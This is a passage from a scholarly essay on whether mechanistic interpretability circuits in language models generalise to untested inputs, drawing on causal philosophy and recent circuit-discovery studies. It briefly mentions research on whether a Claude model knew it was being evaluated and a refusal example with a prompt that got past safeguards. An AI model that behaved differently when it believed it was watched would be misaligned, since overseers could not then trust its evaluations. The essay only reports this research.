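Yet the backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute more when researchers disable the Name Mover Heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers in other language models. Most ablations affected only a few later layers, but sometimes a later layer compensated for part of the ablated layer's effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious explanation for backups.

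The backup heads' equations stayed the same, and only their inputs changed. Whether this breaks modularity depends on how researchers describe the heads. Suppose a circuit diagram includes the generalization "head B adds 0.2 to the logit difference", but B adds 1.5 after researchers ablate head A. Ablating A then changes the generalization for B, which by Woodward's test suggests that the diagram divides the network up wrongly. The researchers could replace the generalization with "B adds 0.2 if A has already copied the name, and 1.5 otherwise". This generalization still holds after they ablate A, so the description may now be modular, although some other ablation could still change it.

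Some compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than from a backup part. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer uses it. Suppose two heads write contributions of sizes 3 and 4 at right angles to each other. Their sum has size 5, so rescaling it to size 1 shrinks the contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers remove the first contribution, the second becomes 1 instead of 0.8, even though the second head's output is the same as before.

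*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only LayerNorm could compensate for an ablation. Zeroing the head's activation sometimes increased the logit difference, even when the head had favoured the right answer. This can happen when a head's contribution is large but only slightly favours that answer. A diagram that gives each head a fixed share of the output cannot represent this effect, however many backup heads it includes.

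*Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) quotes the original wording of MECH, which makes it a condition on "a representation" of a mechanism. So there is no single right level at which to apply MECH, and each description of a network has to meet the condition separately. The complete set of equations easily meets the first three requirements, since it describes organised parts whose generalizations are invariant and independently changeable. The fourth requirement is that the representation should let us see how the output will vary if someone changes a part. A person can hardly see this from millions of weights, although a computer can calculate it.

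A circuit diagram with a few labelled groups of heads is much easier to follow than the network's equations, but its invariance and modularity need separate evidence. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, calls causal systems "epistemically convenient" when experimenters can vary one cause and hold the others fixed. A network's equations are convenient in this sense because engineers designed them as separate operations. Nobody designed the Name Mover Heads, and training doesn't guarantee that they and the other groups will be separable in the same way. Researchers can test this by ablating one group at a time and checking whether their generalizations about the other groups still give the right values.

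## Does invariance on tested inputs justify predictions about untested ones?

If a circuit passes all of these tests, the researchers know that their explanation is invariant under the interventions they tried, on the inputs they tried. Since Woodward only requires a relationship to hold under some interventions, the explanation could still fail on an untested input. A network small enough to work out by hand shows that this can happen even when every test gives a perfect result.

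### A network with two units

Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input, x, and two units, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 10). Its output is

y = A − 2B = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 10)

Researchers test the network on values of x from 0 to 10. In this range x − 10 is never positive, so B is always 0 and the output always equals x. They conclude that the network computes y = x with a circuit that contains only A.

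Their experiments all support this. Setting B to zero changes nothing, because B is already zero. Mean ablation replaces the 0 with an average of 0, and resample ablation and activation patching copy in a 0 from another run. The circuit's outputs match the full network's exactly. Interventions on A also go as expected. If x is 8 and the researchers copy in A's value from a run where x was 3, the output is 3. If they set A to 15, far outside its usual range, the output is 15, because x is still 8 and B is still 0.

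Then someone enters 15, so A is 15, B is 5, and the output is 15 − 10 = 5. For inputs above 10, the output is 20 − x, which falls as the input rises.

The researchers made no mistake in their experiments. The generalization "y = A" is invariant under every possible intervention on A, provided B stays at zero. That is a background condition, and entering 15 changes it. A proper intervention on A leaves B unchanged, so it gives good evidence about A's effect on the output but not about what else a larger input would activate.

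The researchers could have discovered B without trying a larger input. If they force B to 5 when x is 8, the output is 8 − 10 = −2. Under the rule about overlapping ranges that Craver and colleagues apply to the roundworm, this edit is poor evidence about B's role on the tested inputs, where B does nothing. But it shows that B has a large potential influence, in Haavelmo's sense. It doesn't show which inputs activate B, or whether any do. If an earlier layer capped x at 10, no input could activate B and the edit would be a false alarm.

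The researchers can also answer these questions by reading the weights, since x − 10 is positive exactly when x is above 10. The complete formula is right for every input, tested or not, because it defines what the network computes. Only the simplified explanation, "y = x", failed at 15. Fitting a formula to the outputs from the same tests would also have given "y = x", so looking inside the network gave the researchers no advantage when they looked only at its active parts.

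### More inputs of the same kind

Some predictions about untested inputs are easy to justify. If researchers draw their test inputs at random, they can estimate how well an explanation will do on further inputs drawn in the same way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out the statistics. Let D be the distribution of inputs, Π the distribution of interventions, and Z a score between 0 and 1 for how much the explanation and the network disagree on one test. Fidelity is then

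F = 1 − E[Z]

where E[Z] is the average disagreement over inputs from D and interventions from Π. To estimate F to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent tests. For an error of at most five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 tests.

This reasoning needs no theory of mechanisms, and it works equally well for a behavioural fit. But it covers only D and Π. If researchers drew 738 numbers between 0 and 10, "y = x" would get a perfect score, but that score would be no evidence about 15. The choice of interventions matters too. In one of Asiaee's examples, an evaluator swaps each variable in the explanation with probability p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the interventions much more severe, so the resulting score supports a different claim.

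### Predictions that follow from the weights

We can also predict the two-unit network's outputs far outside the tested range without running it. If x is 1,000, the output is 20 − 1,000 = −980. We deduce this from the weights, so it is as certain as the arithmetic. We can also prove that the simple explanation holds for every x from 0 to 10, including the fractions nobody tried, because B is zero throughout that range and therefore y = x.

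Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for small transformers. They trained 151 one-layer models, each with a single attention head and no multilayer perceptron, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation of how the models work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

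The crudest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of the model, and it would be impractical for longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and possibly one other. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model of this design is right on all the related simple sequences, it must be right on the original. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases, about 262,000. The shorter proof takes roughly four million times less computation than running every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

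Even shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. One of them cuts the computation by about another factor of sixteen but guarantees only 70.2%. Some versions guarantee almost nothing.

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of a network to the most damaging values. In the two-unit network, a proof for inputs from 0 to 20 that treated B as unexplained noise would have to allow for B being as high as 10, so it could not establish that y = x. Testing the worst case therefore reveals a problem that could not be seen in the average over familiar inputs.

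This kind of pessimism weakens guarantees more in larger networks. If each of fifty steps could be off by 10% and all the errors went the same way, the result could be more than a hundred times too large. Actual errors often partly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason. Even in their one-layer models, Gross and colleagues found that simplifying several matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They think this could be a serious obstacle in practice, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

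A guarantee about average accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. The models' copying step is least dependable for numbers up to about 6, and only around 0.012% of random sequences consist entirely of such numbers. Someone who used a model only on those sequences could learn little about its accuracy from the average over all sequences. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to other distributions, but someone has to choose the distribution and redo the calculation.

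*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to evaluate causal explanations of networks, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Gross and colleagues found evidence of this. One of their simplifications assumes that attention depends only on a number's size, and the guarantees were stronger for models that fit this assumption more closely.

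These proofs use the weights and the definition of the task to justify predictions about untested inputs, without relying on invariance. For a typical circuit in a language model, researchers have no such proof, only experiments on a sample of sentences.

### Is the mechanism the same in the new case?

Without a proof, anyone who uses a mechanism to make a prediction about a new input has to show that the input lies inside the explanation's domain of invariance. The philosopher Daniel Steel has studied how biologists and social scientists try to show this when they apply findings from one population to another.

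If we assume that a finding carries over unless we know of a reason why it wouldn't, extrapolation is easiest to justify when we know least, because we then know of the fewest differences. Trott makes this point in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. A better approach is to check that the same mechanism operates in both the population studied and the target population. But this leads to a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. We have to establish that the two are alike "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target", since if we already knew it, there would be nothing left to extrapolate.

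Khosrowi (2019) gives a simple illustration in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose X causes Y in population A through the mechanism X → Z → Y, and we want to know whether X causes Y in population B. We could check whether X affects Z in B and whether Z affects Y in B. If both are true, we have normally learned that X causes Y in B, and we didn't need the study of A.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the mechanism in the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. They can often focus on late stages through which any effect on the outcome must pass, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens at those stages.

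Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Nobody could ethically test it on people. Rats, mice and humans all process the toxin similarly at first, but mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The product also causes a particular mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to humans, although nobody had traced the whole process in a human.

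Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that this escapes the circle. Comparing humans with rats required studies of human metabolism and human cells, which they argue make the rat experiments redundant. This seems too strong, because knowing how people metabolise a toxin doesn't by itself show that the toxin gives them cancer. The rat experiments added evidence connecting the metabolism to tumours.

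Another of their objections, which is harder to answer, is that researchers may not know whether they have found all the routes to the outcome. Doctors once gave certain heart patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, reasonably expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. In a randomised trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected. Unit B could be missed in the same way, because someone who examined only unit A would find it working identically at 8 and at 15.

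Neural networks change Steel's problem in some respects. Researchers can record every activation on a new input, but the same run produces the output, so they no longer need to predict it. They can also easily find a late stage that every influence must pass through. In a transformer, everything that affects the next token ends up in the residual stream at the last position. By then, however, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so comparing two inputs at that stage is almost the same as comparing the answers.

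Forecasts are most useful for inputs that nobody has yet, such as the requests a model will receive after its release. Khosrowi distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which explains an effect already observed in the target, from predictive extrapolation, where neither the intervention nor its effect has occurred there yet. Aflatoxin was an attributive case, because people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed liver cancer. Forecasts about a language model's future inputs are predictive. Khosrowi argues that comparative process tracing is much less helpful for prediction when researchers have only the quantitative data that economists prefer, and suggests they also look for other kinds of evidence. The most researchers can do for a language model is collect some examples of the new kind of input, check whether the circuit works the same way on them, and assume that the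 rest will be similar.

Knowing about mechanisms can still give people a reason not to extrapolate. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on patients aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients. According to Howick and colleagues, doctors should have suspected the danger, since the liver breaks down the drug and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. Similarly, someone who knows about unit B has a reason to distrust "y = x" above 10. Finding one reason why an explanation might fail takes less knowledge than showing that there are none.

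### When can a result be carried over?

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out which assumptions would justify applying a causal finding from one population to another. They call a finding transportable if experiments in the original population and observations of the new one are enough to calculate the effect in the new population.

In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z a person's age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York. If the effect of the treatment within each age group is the same in both cities, then

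P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

where the sum runs over all the age groups. Suppose that 80% of younger people and 40% of older people recover when treated. If Los Angeles has equal numbers of each, 60% of its people would recover. If a quarter of New Yorkers are younger and three quarters are older, the figure for New York is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

The formula is correct only if age-specific effects are the same in both cities, and this condition can fail. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, people with equal skill in the two cities will differ in age and may respond differently to the treatment. If the two cities also have the same mix of ages, we should ignore the difference in skill and use the Los Angeles result unchanged.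 The data on treatment, outcome and skill can look the same whichever formula is correct, so choosing the right one requires knowing why the cities differ.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal diagram with extra arrows pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Omitting one of these arrows means assuming that the mechanism is the same. They acknowledge that a selection diagram takes more knowledge to draw than a causal diagram for one population, but they regard that knowledge as necessary for any justified transfer.

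We can apply the same formula to a circuit. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on short sentences and by 1 on long ones, and that researchers tested equal numbers of each. The average effect is 2. On new material with 90% long sentences, the average should be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, if the effect at each length stays the same. If the new sentences also differ in grammar, and grammar changes the effect, the prediction may be wrong.

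The calculation also needs a measured effect for every type of input in the new material. It can correct for a different mix of short and long sentences if both types were tested. For the two-unit network, it would cover any new mix of inputs between 0 and 10 but not an input of 15. Extending a result to a new range requires either assuming the shape of the relationship there or examining the weights.

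Networks have one advantage here. Khosrowi points out that two populations can differ in how common features are, in how strongly one variable affects another, and in which variables affect which. In a trained network's complete diagram, the connections and their strengths are the same for every input, so a selection diagram that included every activation would need only one extra arrow, pointing to the input. But a circuit diagram omits some components, and its connections may seem to change when one of those components becomes active.

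### What do interpretability researchers claim?

Joshi and colleagues think interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports, and use Pearl's "causal ladder" to describe how. The lowest rung is association, the middle is the effect of interventions, and the top is counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, researchers can conclude that information about refusal is present there, but not that the model uses it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the replacement has this effect under the tested conditions. At the top rung, the question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past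 its safeguards. Joshi and colleagues write that the answer doesn't extend to other inputs without a structural model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others.

Climbing the ladder therefore doesn't solve the problem of untested inputs. The top rung also may not be hard to reach in a network, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. A network's complete equations are also a structural model, so the difficulty arises only when researchers replace them with a circuit.

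Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common the mismatch is. They compared the rung of each paper's method with the rung its wording suggests. For example, activation patching counts as an intervention, while "the model encodes X" or "the circuit" counts as a counterfactual claim. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could suggest more than the method supports. The proportion was 47% when they did not count as a mismatch wording that may be only convention, such as "the" in "the circuit". Papers about finding circuits had the highest average rate, 64%.

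These figures are rough. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original labelling with human oversight, and people checked 43 of the claims against the papers. When the researchers ran the same model again with a fixed prompt, it labelled only 41.9% of claims as mismatched. The labels from seven language models agreed only moderately on which claims went too far. The researchers also ignored the caution in wording such as "may encode" when scoring claims. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns how readers might take the wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable. The evidence bears only indirectly on extrapolation, because a claim can match its rung and still fail on a new kind of prompt.

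A second position paper is more concerned with unstated assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, published in May 2026, Lin and Liu borrow a norm from economics, where researchers who claim to have found a cause are expected to state what must be true for their data to establish it. For activation patching they list three such assumptions:

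- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- The measure of behaviour reflects the property that the researchers care about.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes, and three more did so to some extent. Two human coders then examined 30 papers and also found no section on assumptions. This second result is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would normally be in the main text. Lin and Liu also chose the original ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't measure how common the practice is in the field.

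Their distinction between validating an explanation and identifying a mechanism is still useful, but a list of assumptions must also specify a range of inputs. On inputs from 0 to 10, unit A accounts for everything the two-unit network does, and patching from other inputs in that range never activates unit B. The first two assumptions hold on that range, but "y = x" fails at 15.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

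Even a complete set of tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so they could check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and performed the task perfectly.

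Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. For any one circuit, they found several consistent ways to interpret the units as logical steps. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and each matched in more than one place.

When several explanations fit the tested inputs, the choice between them matters for prediction only if they give different outputs for new inputs, which they may. For example, the XOR formulas a + b − 2ab and |a − b| give the same output whenever a and b are each 0 or 1, which covers all four inputs in the task. But if a and b are both 0.5, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A network can match at most one of them there, and testing it on the original four inputs can't show which.

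Networks this small may have more or fewer interchangeable explanations than large ones, and nobody can check every candidate in a language model. Still, the experiments show that researchers can't assume a perfect score identifies the one mechanism that will also operate on untested inputs.

### Does it matter whether the explanation is right?

Some researchers would say that this asks too much of explanations. Méloux and colleagues themselves mention a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from ambitiously trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on concrete safety problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is something researchers can measure now that stands in for what they ultimately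 want.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model was aware that it was being evaluated. In that work, the simple technique of adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Someone who wants to influence a model's behaviour may reasonably prefer a crude method that demonstrably works to a detailed circuit of uncertain value.

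Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced that success will also be present in the real situation. Their evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Some probes built on sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few features, failed when the data changed. They think the training data had not determined which features would carry over.

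This shows that pragmatists also need a premise connecting the tested cases with the new ones, but not that causal theory can supply it. A pragmatist could make the proxy task more varied. With the two-unit network, a task that included inputs up to 20 would expose the error in "y = x" without any theory. Causal analysis adds a more specific idea of where to look, which is at whatever stayed constant throughout the tests. In that network, this was unit B.

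## Does the same circuit operate when the inputs change?

To find a circuit's domain of invariance, researchers have to change the inputs and check whether their explanation still holds. In Woodward's terms, the variables in a circuit explanation are usually the activations of the components it includes. Features of the text, such as its wording and the frequency of its words, are background conditions unless they are also part of the explanation. A new sentence often changes both the activations and the background conditions, so it is a less controlled test than patching a single activation, but it is closer to how people use a model.

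### A circuit that did better than its model

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes on the indirect object task when a sentence repeats both names, but they tested only the full model on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the isolated circuit on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

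They used 200 prompts of each of three kinds. The first kind was ordinary, like the one about Mary and John at the store. The second kind added the sentence "Mary was happy" before the gift was mentioned, so both names occurred twice. The third kind also added "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurred three times, and a procedure that discards the most repeated name should output "John".

The table gives the average logit difference in favour of "Mary". The last column is for larger circuits that Nainani and colleagues found afterwards.

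| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model's preference for the right name weakened as "Mary" was repeated, but the original circuit's preference barely changed. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit's logit difference was about 2.6 times the model's. Yet most heads in the circuit attended to the same words as before, and their attention typically changed by less than 0.05.

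Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit did so well because of the way researchers isolate a circuit. They call the effect "S2 hacking", after their label for the second occurrence of the subject, "John". It works like this:

1. In ordinary prompts, only "John" recurs. The paths from other words to the Duplicate Token Heads have little effect on the output, so the original circuit leaves them out.
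2. To test the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages. In the new prompts, this removes the signal that "Mary" recurs as well, because that signal travels along the omitted paths.
3. One Duplicate Token Head, which responds about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, now favours the second "John".
4. This bias carries over to two Induction Heads and then to an S-Inhibition Head. In the full model, that head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much.
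5. The Name Mover Heads therefore attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

The ablation had in effect supplied the circuit with the name to discard. Ordinary prompts could not have exposed the problem, because they contain only one repeated name. In Haavelmo's terms, the omitted paths had a large potential influence but almost no factual influence on the original prompts.

The circuit therefore contained the right parts but did not reproduce the model's behaviour. Someone relying on the isolated circuit would have expected three Marys to cause the model no difficulty, while someone relying on the verbal procedure would have expected the model to fail. In fact, the model did worse than usual but still preferred the right name, with a logit difference of 2.12, or odds of about eight to one in favour of "Mary" over "John".

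Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again using the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, but the circuit needed 10 connections beyond the original 110 for the second kind of prompt and 20 beyond the original 110 for the third. With these connections, faithfulness was 0.77 for the second kind and 0.79 for the third. The new connections handle the extra Marys in the same way that the old ones handle the second "John", so someone who knew that Duplicate Token Heads respond to any repeated name might have predicted them. It would have been harder to predict which repeated name the model discards. This seems to depend partly on a Previous Token Head that attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

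The diagram of heads and connections has no path for the repetition of "Mary", so repeating the name changes only a background condition for the diagram. But the procedure "discard any name that occurs twice" has the number of times each name occurs as a variable, so the same prompts test the procedure by changing that variable, and it fails. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit carries over surprisingly well. This is fair as a description of the heads, but they established it by finding new circuits on the new prompts, not by predicting the behaviour from the old circuit.

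### Circuits for rare and common words

Researchers who look for a circuit separately on each kind of input often find different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences mean that the model is doing something different. In their main copying task, a prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should output the sixth. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control that mixed the bands. To find each circuit, they used an automatic method that removed every connection that made little difference to the output. They repeated this three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

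In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band, found with different samples of words, shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. Circuits from different bands shared almost as much, 36.6%, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. They also copied activations between prompts from different bands. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, almost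 exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They call the misleading differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, with the first token of the prompt showing which to follow. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other in these models.

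This study varied word frequency, which is a background condition for a copying circuit, and swapped activations, which changes the circuit's own variables. It therefore provides unusually good evidence of invariance, though over a limited domain. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rare ones. When the researchers put the target before the five words instead of after them, the one model they tried could not do the task at all, so there was no circuit to find.

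Rephrasing a sentence may change the circuit more than replacing its vocabulary. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Since people can express a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers all of them.

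The copying results show that low overlap is not enough to establish that different templates use different mechanisms, although almost no overlap is much more striking than 37%. Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models with a fixed sentence pattern, and found that circuits from different frequency bands worked almost equally well on one another's sentences. The two results are compatible, because one study changed the template and the other changed only the words in it. To find out whether the mechanisms differ between templates, researchers need to run the circuit from one template on sentences from another.

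### One circuit that contains several mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote variants of each task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant and measured its faithfulness on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than the estimated noise. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7.

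In one of the tasks, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found from questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections than circuits for distant ones, and transferred better.

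An explanation like "the model finds the box and copies its contents" doesn't mention position, so position is a background condition. The circuit for the first object therefore has a narrow domain of invariance, even though all these questions seem like the same task to a person.

Researchers can miss such limits if they look for a single circuit using a mixture of examples. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed box questions with addition problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition, so the two mechanisms are clearly different. Yet a single circuit found from an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of the connections in this mixed-data circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits,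 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

A circuit can therefore be highly faithful and still contain two separate mechanisms. A researcher who assumed that such a circuit carried out one procedure could describe it wrongly and then make wrong predictions about a third kind of input, even though the circuit had passed its tests on the first two.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. Their method estimates how much each connection contributes to the model's answer on each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, it placed at least 87% of the examples in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For four of these pairs,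 the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

They also specified in advance how many groups the method should look for within each task. They don't say how to assign a new example to a group, which a forecast would require. Running the model on the example to find its group would bring back the extrapolator's circle.

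### What a stability guarantee covers

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when researchers change the set of examples from which they find it. The guarantee does not extend to new inputs.

The method deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times with different deletions. It keeps a component if the algorithm selects it in more than a proportion τ of such runs, and rules it out if the algorithm omits it equally consistently. It abstains on the others, which it also leaves out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, every decision to keep a component or rule it out will then stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples in total, where

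r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. This gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger sets of examples, they reached 59.

The guarantee concerns the researchers' choice of evidence, not what Woodward would call the circuit's own variables or its background conditions. Suppose the method were applied to the two-unit network, using inputs between 0 and 10, and ruled out unit B with a guarantee for one change. It would still rule out B if one of the inputs were replaced with 15, so the explanation "y = x" would be provably stable but wrong at 15. Anani and colleagues mention other work that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to the input. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but so far it works only for small models.

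They tested their circuits off-distribution by changing the kind of image. They found a circuit for each of 100 classes of object in the image classifier ResNet-101, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then tried the circuits on four other collections. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. On a collection of corrupted images, the figures were 57%, 72% and 92%.

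These results have the same problem as S2 hacking, although they look like excellent extrapolation. The researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing everything outside the circuit also removes much of what could lead the network to give another answer. In addition, the researchers reported each circuit's accuracy at whichever size worked best on that collection. The crocodile circuit may contain useful information about crocodiles, but it is right 94% of the time and the network is right 7% of the time, so the circuit is a very poor guide to the network.

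The experiments suggest that unstable components often respond to features that don't define the class. For the class "digital watch", many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Removing such components could help researchers who want to know which features define a class. But if the full network relies on wrists, a forecast of its mistakes has to account for that.

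### When the method of comparison decides the answer

Small choices in the analysis can also affect whether two circuits count as "the same". Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short proofs written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

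When Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each circuit, the average overlap on successful predictions was 0.666, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, which tends to select the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. The same tie-breaking rule could make a circuit seem to persist across inputs, although this comparison changed the network rather than the input and so doesn't measure one circuit's domain of invariance.

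Another of their experiments did vary the inputs, comparing proofs that used a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, with proofs that combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In the models that had gained most from further training on combined proofs, 16% to 34% of the components in the circuits for combined proofs did not appear in any of the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs.

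Sheng and Fu ablated these extra components in the model with mostly zero weights, which changes the circuit's own variables. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% on every task to between 29.5% and 94% across tasks. Accuracy on simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Someone who knew only the circuits for the simple proofs would miss parts that the model needs to combine them.

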